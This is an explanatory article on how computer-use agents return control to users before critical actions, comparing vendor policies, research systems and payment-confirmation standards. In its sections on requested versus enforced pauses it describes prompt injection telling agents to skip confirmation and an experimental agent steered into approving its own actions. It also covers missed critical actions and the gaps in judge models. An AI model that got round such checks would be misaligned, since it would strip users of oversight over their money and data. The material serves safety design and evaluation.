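# Conditional automation for computer control agents: when an AI agent acts alone and when it returns control to the user

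## What conditional automation means for an agent that uses a computer

A computer control agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI system that carries out a user's instructions by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through similar means such as short scripts that press the same buttons. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "order the same printer paper as last time", and the agent opens the browser, finds the shop, fills the basket and goes to the checkout. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer models that can do this.

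How much of a task the agent does alone is a design choice. Conditional automation is a middle option in which the agent decides most steps itself but returns control to the user for critical actions, such as making a payment. The user does almost none of the clicking but still makes the few decisions where a mistake would do harm. For this to work, the agent has to recognize those decisions, and the user has to check carefully when the agent stops.

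### The agent's loop

Google's *Computer use*, the company's documentation for developers, describes the process in four steps:

1. A program written by the developer sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position.
3. The program executes the action.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until the task ends.

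The model reads the screen and plans actions, and a surrounding program carries them out. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a similar guide, compares this program to hands on the keyboard and mouse. Between steps 2 and 3, the program can hold an action back and ask the user. Google's models can attach a safety decision at that point, which marks the action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation, or as blocked.

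Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the same loop in the notation of agent theory. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and, given the instruction *i*, draws an action from its policy π:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *i*)

The agent observes only part of the computer's state. A screenshot shows the window in front but not everything else that is running, so a button's effect may depend on things the agent cannot see, such as a saved bank card or the number of people on a mailing list. The agent must also convert a plan like "click submit button" into a basic action, click(*x*, *y*), a step researchers call grounding. Nothing in the resulting action distinguishes a harmless click from a harmful one. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 basic operations, including taking a screenshot, typing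 text and left-clicking at a pair of pixel coordinates. In one of its examples, a left click at (512, 742) opens a web browser, but the same click on a different screen could empty a mailbox.

An agent that controls a computer by clicking can press any visible button. By contrast, a program that deals with a shop through purpose-built commands can do only what those commands allow, so it cannot pay if the developer leaves out a payment command. OpenAI warns developers that computer use "can reach the same sites, forms, and workflows that a person can", and advises them to run the agent in an isolated browser with a list of permitted sites and actions. Such a list limits the agent, but on a permitted site it can still press most of what the logged-in user could.

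Newer designs also make it harder to decide where the agent should pause. Anthropic's models can return several actions in one response, so a single response may both fill in a purchase form and place the order. Anthropic therefore tells developers to put any human check before each action rather than before each response. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface instead of issuing clicks one at a time. One script can perform many actions, so the environment that runs the script has to enforce the permissions.

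### Four ways to divide the work

Sager and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. Under full automation, the agent is in control and the designers assume that no human is involved. Under conditional automation, the agent is in control but can hand control back to the human for critical actions. Under partial automation, the human is in control and gives the agent one simple sub-task; their example is a web browser's form-filling function. Under assistance, the human stays in control throughout and the software only makes suggestions, as the writing tool Grammarly does.

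They present these as settings for a developer to choose, according to how much damage an error could do. An agent that discloses confidential medical records does far more harm than one that plays the wrong music video. The developer can also limit what the agent can do, for example by withholding permission to delete files, and can combine the two measures.

Sager and colleagues warn that, under conditional automation, the agent may overlook critical actions. They cite AppAgent v2, a phone agent from 2024 that decides for itself which actions are critical. This safeguard is weak because it relies on the judgement of the same system whose mistakes it is meant to contain. For payments, Sager and colleagues suggest external validation, meaning approval through a separate payment system that the agent cannot operate.

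They also remarked that most research on these agents was about full automation. That seems fair for the years their papers covered, 2018 to 2024, but later work has made it outdated. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early browser agent, already described a policy of asking the user before any action that affects the state of the world. By 2026 the developer documentation of all three companies dealt with human confirmation, and researchers had published scales of autonomy with a separate level for agents that stop for the user. However, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) still found research and development concentrated on automating tasks, probably in part because benchmarks score how well an agent finishes alone.

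### The comparison with cars

The word "conditional" comes from driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued its scale of driving automation in 2014. The revised version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). Sager and colleagues' four arrangements have nearly the same names as levels 5, 3, 2 and 1.

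At level 3 the car does all of the driving under limited conditions, and a "fallback-ready" user responds when the system issues a request to intervene. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, says this person does not have to watch the road in the meantime but must always be available to resume driving. SAE International (2016) gives the example of a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams. When the feature reaches a crash scene, which it cannot handle, it issues a request, and the driver takes over and steers around the wreck.

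As in conditionally automated driving, the person does not have to watch between requests, so they may know little about what led up to a decision when the agent asks them to make it.

A car with conditional automation asks the driver to take over when it cannot handle a situation. A computer control agent also asks for help when it cannot continue, such as when a page demands a password it does not have, but it also asks when it could continue and the stakes are high. At a checkout, for example, the agent is able to click "Place order" but is supposed to stop first because the money belongs to someone else. A missed request is hard for the agent to detect because it produces no error. The order goes through, a thank-you page loads, and the agent continues to its next step.

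A computer user also responds differently from the driver in SAE's example, who takes the wheel and has to look at the road. The user often just clicks "approve", possibly without looking at anything, and the agent does the rest.

SAE's levels describe the role the design expects of each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Likewise, calling an agent's automation "conditional" means that a user is supposed to decide, but it isn't evidence that the user did. The definition has been criticized even for cars. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* derives an optimal design for the request to intervene and argues that a level 3 system with this design needs a fuller description than "conditional driving automation".

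### Two scales that do not line up

Researchers have since made scales for AI agents, and anyone who compares them by number will go wrong. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role of the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level 4, the approver comes in only when the agent meets something it cannot settle alone, such as a dead end, a missing password or a consequential action that needs signing off. (Agents at the lower levels stop for these things too, but they also consult the user about ordinary steps.)

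*How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) proposes six levels for agents that work through graphical interfaces, inspired by SAE's scale. In its example of level 3 (conditional automation), an agent setting a weekday alarm runs into an unexpected permission request, alerts the user and waits for confirmation. In its example of level 4 (high automation), an agent takes sales figures from a database, makes a chart and emails it to the user's boss, stopping only if a login prompt appears.

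| What happens | Feng and colleagues | Feng and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| The software suggests, the user acts | Level 1, operator | Level 1, minimal assistance |
| The agent waits for the user to approve a step | Level 4, approver | Level 3, conditional automation |
| The agent asks the user for a login | Level 4, approver | Level 4, high automation |
| The agent finishes with no input from the user | Level 5, observer | Level 5, full automation |

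The mismatch arises because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, while Feng and Chen's levels rise largely with ability. For Feng and colleagues, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Feng and Chen's level 5 is an agent that could work in any software. Products are hard to place on either scale. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2, presumably because the user could take control at any time, although asking for approval of consequential actions marks their level 4. A level number is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular agent will stop before a particular payment.

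### The terms

There is no definitive list of critical actions. For Operator, OpenAI graded actions by their potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could undo the result. When a user wants new shoes, for example, searching for them and opening the checkout page are ordinary steps, but completing the purchase is critical. Anthropic advises developers to have a human confirm decisions that might have meaningful real-world consequences. Steps before the final one can also be critical. OpenAI's guidance counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, so the agent should ask the user before it starts typing.

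Most of the mistakes at issue are mundane. OpenAI ran the Operator model without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The table below uses one task, buying shoes online, for all its examples. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

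| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical action | A step that needs the user's decision because a mistake would be costly, hard to reverse or would affect other people | Clicking "Place order" |
| Confirmation | The agent pauses and describes a step, the user approves or rejects it, and the agent carries it out if approved | "One pair, size 42, €90. Shall I place the order?" |
| Takeover | The user carries out the step personally, then lets the agent continue | The user types in the card number |
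| Pre-approval | Permission for a critical action given in advance, in the original instruction or a standing rule | "You may log in to my account at the shop" |
| Missed critical action | A critical action that the agent carries out without returning control | The agent places the order without asking |
| Needless request | A request for the user's decision on a step that did not need it | "May I sort the results by price?" |
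| Recall | The share of critical actions for which the agent does return control | The agent stops at 18 of 20 critical actions: 90% |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong actions that users reject when asked to approve them | Users reject 4 of 10 orders for the wrong size: 40% |

OpenAI divides actions among takeover, confirmation and pre-approval, which require different levels of user involvement. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password. The agent must ask for confirmation right before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a financial transaction. Pre-approval can be enough for uploading a file or logging in to a site that the user asked the agent to visit. Only the user can give permission; text on a web page and the model's own request to act do not count.

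These boundaries change over time. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a takeover mode in which the user enters login details personally and the agent takes no screenshots of them. The later guidance lets an agent treat the original instruction as permission to log in. The first text concerns a consumer product and the second advises developers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what counts as "critical" depends partly on how much a company trusts its agents at the time. Companies and researchers can also disagree. Feng and Chen's level 4 agent emails the boss without pausing, which is a missed critical action on OpenAI's list, even though the user had asked for the email.

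### Two ways to fail

An agent can make a critical mistake, such as ordering the shoes in the wrong size, either because it does not ask for approval or because it asks and the user approves. Feng and colleagues list two related open problems for their approver level, namely how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval and how to keep disengaged users from rubber-stamping its requests.

The two failures combine, so the user stops a share *r* × *c* of the wrong critical actions, where *r* is the recall and *c* is the catch rate. This assumes that the agent asks about wrong actions as often as about right ones, which may be optimistic, since an agent that has misread a page could easily choose the wrong button and also fail to recognize that the button matters. With the invented figures above, the share stopped is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, and nearly two thirds of the mistakes go through.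 Perfect recall would raise the share stopped only to 40%.

An agent can reach perfect recall by asking about every step, but it would then make many needless requests. These could cause approval fatigue, in which the user starts approving requests without checking them, and that would lower *c*.

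## How agents are built to recognise critical actions and return control

Research papers and developer documentation describe how designers intend an agent to recognise a critical action and what should happen next, but they are not evidence of what happens when people use the agent. "The agent asks before it pays" can mean that a program blocks the payment until the user answers, or only that someone has instructed a language model to ask.

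Developers use three methods to recognise critical actions. The model that operates the computer can flag its own next step as critical, the developer can write fixed rules for certain actions or websites, or a second model can check each step before it happens. Many systems combine these methods.

### The acting model judges its own next step

In the simplest design, the model that operates the device also determines when to return control to the user. *AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an Android phone agent that works this way. The agent inspects the current screenshot and switches to manual mode if the next steps involve an account password, a payment or another private matter. The user carries out those steps and types "finish", and the agent resumes the task.

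Because this is a takeover, the user has to make the payment themselves instead of approving it with one click, so they at least see the payment page.

Li and colleagues scored how well the agent completed three sets of phone tasks, one of which had 158 tasks in 13 popular apps, but they did not measure whether the safety check works. The check appears only in an illustrated example, in which the agent stops. They did not count how often the agent carried on at sensitive screens where it should have stopped, so the check's recall is unknown. One example is not enough to support their statement that the check "ensures that sensitive tasks remain secure".

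The agent picks buttons by number, using labels drawn over the screenshot, and one reported limitation is that it can get confused when a button itself contains a number. Checkout pages contain many numbers, such as prices, sizes and quantities. An agent that confuses two of them may judge one step harmless and then carry out another.

### Fixed rules for actions and websites

A fixed rule pauses the agent based on something a program can check without judgement, such as a website's address. For example, watch mode in OpenAI's Operator automatically paused the agent on certain sites, such as email services, whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task on returning.

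Watch mode does not depend on the agent recognizing any particular step. However, it only confirms that the user is present, and someone with the page open may not be reading it. The user also has to stay and supervise, which removes part of the appeal of conditional automation and makes watch mode closer to level 2 than to level 3 on the scale used for cars.

OpenAI considered some tasks too risky for Operator to perform at all. It was supposed to refuse banking transactions, for example. These refusals also relied on the model's judgement. On an artificial test set, Operator refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused.

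The agent built into Google's Chrome browser needs the user's confirmation before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). It also needs confirmation before Chrome signs in to a site with a saved password.

Anthropic has similar rules for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude asks for permission before it accesses financial sites and cannot open some other types of site, such as known piracy sites. Anthropic says it has probably not covered every site in these categories.

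Lists can miss sites where critical actions happen. An ordinary shoe shop, for example, would probably not be on a list of sensitive sites, although it takes the user's money. Lists are also coarse, because permission to open a bank's website lets the agent make a large transfer as well as view the balance, unless another check intervenes.

UFO² (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft research system for Windows and the successor to an agent called UFO, decides when to ask the user based on the action rather than the website. It uses a separate agent for each application. (The paper calls these "AppAgents", but they are unrelated to the phone agent of that name.) Each agent is always in one of four states: continue, pending, finish or fail. When an action matches predefined risk criteria, the agent enters the pending state, stops and asks the user. It proceeds only if the user explicitly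 agrees, and otherwise abandons the action. Examples of risky actions include deleting important files, closing a program with unsaved work and switching on a webcam.

The rule for returning control is only partly fixed. Users or administrators write the risk criteria in ordinary language in the agent's instructions, and the agent decides whether an action matches them. The agent also reports its own state with each action it chooses. If it fails to recognise that a file is important, it stays in the "continue" state and deletes the file.

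UFO² has two other protections, but neither guards against critical mistakes. When the agent plans several actions at once, the program checks before each one that the button is still visible and enabled. This prevents clicks on buttons that have disappeared, but a "Delete" button can also pass the check. The agent can also work in a separate desktop window, so that it doesn't interfere with the user's mouse and keyboard. Programs in that window still run under the user's identity and with the user's logins, so an email the agent sends from there goes out from the user's account.

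Zhang and colleagues write that the safeguard significantly reduces the likelihood of harmful operations. Their two main measures on 203 Windows tasks, the agent's success rate and the number of steps it needed, do not test this claim.

### A second model checks the step

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source prototype that Microsoft built for research on human oversight. Its ActionGuard combines fixed labels with a second model, which they call a judge. It works as follows:

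1. The developer gives every type of action a label: always irreversible (such as uploading a file), maybe irreversible (such as clicking a button) or never irreversible (such as scrolling).
2. Before the agent acts, the program looks up the label.
3. If the label is "never", the action goes ahead. If it is "always", the program asks the user to approve or reject the action.
4. If the label is "maybe", the program sends the proposed action and the history of the task to the judge.
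5. The judge answers only yes or no. If it answers yes, the program asks the user, and if it answers no, the action goes ahead.

The labels handle the easy cases predictably and with little compute. But clicking a button is labelled "maybe", and a browser agent acts mostly by clicking, so the judge makes many of the decisions that matter.

Under its instructions, the judge must require approval for any action that could affect the user's safety or security, other people, data, privacy or the state of the system, or that could be irreversible or complicated to undo. The instructions list submitting a form, sending an email, buying something and typing sensitive information as examples that need approval, and an ordinary search query as one that does not. When unsure, the judge should require approval, which favors recall but leads to more needless requests.

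In a small user study, twelve people used Magentic-UI for tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the basket, while two others preferred more requests than were strictly necessary. Several thought approval was right for payments. Four wanted to be able to change the plan as well as approve or reject it. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the disagreement about adding an item to the basket suggests that no single setting will suit everyone.

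Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system against 24 adversarial scenarios, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions to leak passwords or keys. No attack succeeded against the default configuration. However, the test did not measure ActionGuard's own effect, because several protections were active together. In most of the recorded results, the agent changed its plan and waited for the user to approve the new one, which is a separate safeguard. The agent also ran in an isolated environment that contained nothing valuable to steal.

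In one scenario, the isolation seems to have been the only safeguard that helped. The user told the agent to print the computer's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys. The agent printed them, and the results include no request for permission, although the agent did ask in three similar scenarios involving private files. The user's instruction may have been permission enough, but if printing the variables was a critical action, ActionGuard failed to recognise it.

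The researchers did not measure recall. They also switched the guard off for the standard benchmarks, so those scores do not show how much the pauses slow the agent down.

Chrome's agent has a second model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic. After the main model chooses an action, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal and vetoes it if not. After a veto, the main model must revise its plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly.

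The critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal, not whether the action is critical. If the user asked for shoes, clicking "Place order" serves the goal and should pass. The critic also has so little information that it may not notice the shoes are the wrong size. Google therefore needs a separate pause for purchases, messages and other consequential steps. Parker writes cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. In one example, the agent stops during a T-shirt purchase and offers a button labelled "Take over task".

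For developers who build their own agents, Google offers a similar check as part of its Gemini models. The safety decisions that come with Gemini's actions are the work of an internal system with seven categories:

- financial transactions
- changes to sensitive records, such as health or government records
- emails and messages
- creating accounts
- changing, sharing or deleting files
- cookie banners and privacy prompts
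- legal terms and agreements

Developers can switch some of these off, although the system may still request confirmation. In another version of the documentation, Google notes that an allowed action may arrive without a safety decision. A critical action that the safety system failed to detect would then look the same as one it had cleared.

### OpenAI's policy for developers

The designs so far differ mainly in who recognizes a critical action. OpenAI defines three levels of user involvement and is unusually specific about which actions should count as critical.

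| Level | What the agent may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover required | Nothing; the user carries out the step | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Always confirm at the time of action | Act after the user approves | Deleting data; sending a message; confirming a payment; changing who can access a file; installing downloaded software; solving a CAPTCHA; medical-care actions |
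| Pre-approval sufficient | Act without asking again, if the original instruction allows it | Logging in to a site the user asked it to visit; uploading or renaming files; passing an age check; clicking through a website's "are you sure?" warning |

If the user's permission is missing or unclear, the agent should ask right before the action.

Some of these placements are debatable. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out, yet OpenAI lets the agent solve one if the user agrees. Websites also show "are you sure?" warnings to give people a chance to reconsider, and an agent with pre-approval can click through them before the user sees them. The agent must still ask the user if the underlying action, such as a deletion, is on the always-confirm list.

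OpenAI also says the agent should do as much of the work as it safely can before asking for confirmation, and ask immediately before the risky step, when the details are known. At the checkout, for example, a user can agree to a specific pair of shoes in a specific size and at a specific price. The agent may combine several risky steps in one request only if they are all about to happen and clearly defined. Each request should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data or make the change.

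The agent can ask late for other actions, but it should ask before typing sensitive data such as contact details, financial information and passwords. Typing this data already counts as sending it. The agent should tell the user what it will share, with whom and why, and it must never guess a missing detail.

### The shoe purchase under this policy

Suppose a user writes, "Buy these running shoes from this shop, size 42."

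The agent finds the shoes, chooses the size and puts them in the basket. None of these steps is on OpenAI's lists, so the agent does them alone.

The user named the shop but did not mention an account, so the agent asks before logging in. If the instruction had included "log in to my account", the agent could have done so without asking, but only with a password the user had provided or authorized.

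A delivery address is contact information, so the agent has to ask before typing it: "Shall I give the shop your home address so that it can deliver the shoes?" The agent can't wait until it is about to submit the form, because a web page can read what is in a form before anyone submits it. If the shop already has an address on file, the agent types nothing and doesn't need to ask. The user's only chance to catch an outdated address would then be when confirming the order.

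At payment, the agent asks before typing the card number because it is financial information. It asks again right before clicking "Place order", even though the user already told it to buy the shoes, because OpenAI wants every financial transaction confirmed at the time.

A brief instruction can therefore lead to four requests, for the login, the address, the card number and the order. The agent could combine the address and the card number in one request, but it should not add the order while the delivery cost is still unknown. If the user had written, "Log in to my account, and give this shop my home address and my usual card", only the request for the order would be left.

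The user can avoid interruptions by giving more permission at the start, but they then give it before they have seen the website. If the agent ends up on an imitation of the shop, it might treat that permission as covering the address and card number there too.

Google provides a sample instruction that developers can give to a Gemini agent. Under this instruction, filling in a form counts as preparation, so the agent does it without asking, but it asks the user before the final, irreversible click.

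| Step | OpenAI's policy | Google's sample instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the cookie banner | Not listed by name | Ask |
| Searching and filling the basket | Act | Act |
| Logging in | Act if pre-approved, otherwise ask | Ask |
| Typing the delivery address | Ask, unless the user approved this use | Act |
| Typing the card number | Ask, unless the user approved this use | Ask |
| Accepting the shop's terms | Not listed by name | Ask |
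| Placing the order | Ask | Ask |

Both companies want the agent to ask for confirmation before it places the order, but they differ on several earlier steps. Measuring recall therefore requires choosing one company's list of critical actions first, and an agent that follows one list perfectly would miss critical actions on the other.

### Enforced and requested pauses

A requested pause is an instruction to the model, such as "ask the user before you buy anything". The model usually follows it, but nothing stops the action if it doesn't. With an enforced pause, the program that carries out the model's actions holds the action back until the user answers, whatever the model does.

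In their sample instructions, OpenAI and Google both ask the model to pause. Google also shows developers how to add a command called "yield_to_user", which lets the model return control and give a reason, but the model still has to decide to use it. In the same example, Google removes the model's ability to click. This restriction doesn't depend on the model's choice, because the program has no click command to carry out.

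Requested pauses are particularly weak against malicious websites. Anthropic warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands on a web page even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. A malicious page could therefore include a command to skip the confirmation. Anthropic uses classifiers to scan screenshots for such commands and steer the model to check whether an instruction came from the user. This makes a pause more likely, but the model still has to do the check. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the feature off, for instance when no human is available to answer.

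Before a system can enforce a pause, it has to recognize the critical action. ActionGuard enforces a pause when its judge classifies an action as critical, but if the judge misses a critical action, the program carries it out without delay. The judge's input also includes the task history, which could contain text from a malicious page. The most dependable pauses, though they tend to be the crudest, are those in which a program both recognizes the step and holds it back, such as ActionGuard's "always" label and Chrome's list of sensitive sites.

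An enforced pause works only if the developer implements it correctly. When a Gemini action needs confirmation, the developer's program has to ask the user and then report to Google that the user agreed. In Google's sample code, the function meant to ask the user prints an explanation and immediately returns "CONTINUE". This is obviously a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the agent would never wait for the user's confirmation. The developer also has to decide what happens if the user refuses. According to Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, the program might send the model different feedback or end the session.

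The agent must also be unable to press the approval button itself, so the button should not be on a screen that the agent can operate. Mozannar and colleagues tested an experimental version of Magentic-UI with its protections disabled. By varying the hidden instructions on a web page, they got the agent to log in to its own control interface and approve its own actions. The default version did not do this.

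### What the agent can see during a takeover

Users may assume that an agent stops looking when they take control. Whether it does depends on the system.

Mozannar and colleagues warn that Magentic-UI shares browser screenshots with the model's provider, including any data the user enters in its browser. They advise people to enter only what they would confidently send to such a company. When the user clicks into the browser, the interface displays a message that they are in control, but this means control of the mouse and keyboard, not privacy.

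Li and colleagues write that AppAgent v2 keeps no information from the steps the user performs, but they do not explain how they ensure this. OpenAI said that Operator's takeover mode took no screenshots while the user entered login details.

Chrome avoids part of the problem by removing the need to type a password. With the user's permission, the browser's password manager signs in to the site, and Parker says the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. But the agent can operate the account once the browser has signed in, so the decision to allow a login still matters.

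An agent that sees nothing during a takeover still needs a new screenshot when it resumes, because the user may have changed something. This seems to be why Google's sample instruction includes a reminder to get the latest screen after a confirmation. The new screenshot will show anything still visible, such as a delivery address on an order summary.

### Current defaults

The companies' documents cover different kinds of product, so their defaults are only roughly comparable. Anthropic and Google describe browser agents for consumers. OpenAI's current policy is advice to developers and does not determine how ChatGPT behaves, so the table uses Operator, as released in January 2025, to represent OpenAI's consumer design. Magentic-UI and UFO² are research systems, and their settings may differ from those in Microsoft's commercial products.

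| System | When it returns control by default | What users or developers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | When Claude's own review finds that an action needs approval; before financial sites | Users can require approval for every action or switch off all approvals |
| Chrome's agent (Google, 2025) | Before listed sensitive sites and sign-ins with saved passwords; it tries to pause before purchases and messages | Users can pause, take over or stop the task at any time |
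| Gemini computer-use tool (Google) | When the safety system requires confirmation and the developer's program asks | Developers can switch off some categories |
| Magentic-UI (Microsoft, research) | For approval of the plan, for actions that ActionGuard flags and for websites outside the permitted list | Users can require approval for every action |
| UFO² (Microsoft, research) | When an action matches the risk criteria | Users and administrators can rewrite the criteria |
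| Operator (OpenAI, 2025) | Before actions that affect the outside world; whenever the user leaves certain sites | Users could take control at any time |

Claude in Chrome has the clearest choice of settings, with three modes listed in Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. In "Manually approve", the user allows or denies every action. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action for safety as it works, blocks what it considers unsafe and asks the user when needed. In "Skip all approvals", Claude never pauses to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

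Only the automatic mode fully counts as conditional automation, because Claude decides which steps need the user. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the side panel starts in this mode and remembers the user's choice if they change it. A person who selects "Skip all approvals" for a harmless task will therefore find it still selected for the next task, even if that one involves money.

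On another support page, Anthropic describes a version in which the user approves a plan before Claude starts. Claude may then act within the plan but must still ask before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information. It cannot make purchases, create accounts or trade investments at all. In the shoe example, Claude could fill the basket, but the user would have to place the order. The side panel has no plan to approve, and it isn't clear whether the ban on purchases applies there.

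Google's defaults for developers are less protective in one respect, because the feature that scans screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks the action if it finds any is off by default. Google also advises against using the tool for critical decisions, for sensitive data or where a serious error could not be corrected. Taken literally, this advice rules out many of the tasks for which Google's sample instruction requires the agent to ask for confirmation, such as moving money or changing medical records.

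## Payments approved outside the agent's reach

Sager and colleagues suggest external validation for payments, which means the user must approve a payment in a separate system before the money moves. This protects the user even if the agent clicks "Pay" without recognizing that it is making a payment.

Much of the machinery already exists, because banks needed it against fraud long before agents went shopping.

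### How a bank ties an approval to a payment

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the European Union's technical rules for "strong customer authentication". Payers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

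Under Article 5, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train from Berlin to Munich for Friday morning.

1. The agent finds a ticket for €89, fills in the passenger's details and clicks "Pay".
2. The railway's payment processor contacts the user's bank.
3. The bank's app on the user's phone shows €89 and the name of the railway.
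4. The user authenticates with a fingerprint.
5. The bank accepts a code that is valid only for €89 to this railway, and the payment goes through.

If the fare rises to €98 after step 4, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The agent can start again at the new price, which sends the user a new request. If the agent has chosen Saturday by mistake and that ticket also costs €89, every check passes. The app shows the amount and payee the user expected, and Article 5 does not require it to show a travel date.

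External validation therefore raises recall to 100% for the payments it covers, but the catch rate still depends on the user. The bank's screen may make some mistakes harder to catch than the agent's own request would, because it does not show what the user is buying. But the bank's information, though sparse, does not come from the agent, which might describe the Saturday ticket as a Friday one if it has misread the calendar.

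The rule is looser when several payments are approved together. The code then covers the total and the list of payees, so it would apparently remain valid if an agent swapped the amounts of two invoices in a batch.

The regulation also does not require a second device. A bank can let customers authenticate on a "multi-purpose device", such as the phone they also shop with, if it guards against the device being compromised. The required measures include separate secure environments and checks that nobody has altered the software. These measures defend against malware, but an agent that the user has allowed onto the phone can tap the screen without altering any software. If the agent can open the banking app or read one-time codes in text messages, a fingerprint or PIN that it does not have may be all that stops it from approving a payment. A bank app on a phone the agent cannot control is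 closer to what Sager and colleagues describe.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

Browsers can perform a similar check. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from the organization that develops web standards, describes how a shop can ask the browser to confirm a payment on the bank's behalf:

1. The user registers once with the bank, and the user's device creates a cryptographic key for approving payments.
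2. At a later checkout, the bank sends the shop a random number for this payment and the identifiers of the user's registered keys.
3. The shop passes these to the browser along with the payee, the amount and the card.
4. The browser displays the payment details and asks the user to agree.
5. The user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs the details and the random number.
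6. The shop forwards the signed data to the bank, which compares them with the payment it expects.

The last step guards against a dishonest shop. W3C gives the example of a shop that tells the bank it is charging $100 but has the browser show the user $1. The signed data then contain $1, so the bank can reject the payment. The browser has to display the details in a way a malicious page cannot bypass.

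The signed data identify the payee, the amount and the card, but not the product, so the Saturday ticket passes here too.

The agent's access to the confirmation depends on where the agent runs. The draft uses only authenticators built into the device, such as a laptop's fingerprint reader. An agent in a remote browser can't use that reader and would presumably have to pass the payment to the user's device. If the agent runs on the user's laptop, the confirmation appears on the screen it is using, so it might click to accept the details, but it could not supply the fingerprint.

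The draft also has a mode for testing websites in which the browser acts as if the user had seen and accepted the payment details. The browser should first check that test software is controlling it, but agents can control browsers with the same kind of software. The mode skips the display but not the authentication that follows, so a user could scan a fingerprint without having seen the amount.

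### The Agent Payments Protocol

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user also approves the contents of the basket. AP2 relies on mandates, signed digital records of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money.

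AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, treats the agent as "a potential attacker". The user therefore gives approval on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that ordinary program code controls, with no language model involved. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps when the user is present:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop returns a signed copy of the checkout.
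2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, who authenticates, and signs them with the user's key.
4. The provider of the payment method checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with its basket, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same basket.

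Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout. The hash is a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes. If someone switches the ticket from Friday to Saturday after the user has approved it, the payment fails even though the price is the same. Article 5 doesn't protect against such a switch. If the agent chose Saturday from the start and the checkout includes the date, the user can see the mistake before signing but still has to notice it.

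The separation is weaker in some arrangements. One company can fill several or all of the protocol's roles, and the agent's maker can put the Trusted Surface in its own app. In one variant, that company's key signs in place of the user's. The language model still cannot approve the purchase, but the shop and the bank have to rely on the company's assurance that the user approved it. According to PayPal, which supports the protocol, trust currently depends on signed mandates and lists of approved participants.

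AP2 also protects only purchases made through it. A computer control agent can open the same shop's ordinary checkout page and click "Pay" without a mandate.

### Limits signed in advance

In the protocol's other mode, the user is absent when the agent pays. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a user who wants a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100. The agent restates the request as it interpreted it, and the user authenticates and approves "open" mandates that set limits on the purchase. When the agent later finds a suitable offer, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits.

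A user can limit the agent's payments to specific shops, products, payment methods, price ranges and dates. In one sample, the agent may buy a particular pair of gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200, and the permission expires after an hour. A user can also set much broader limits, such as letting the agent reuse a mandate once a month for up to twelve payments, with a cap on the total.

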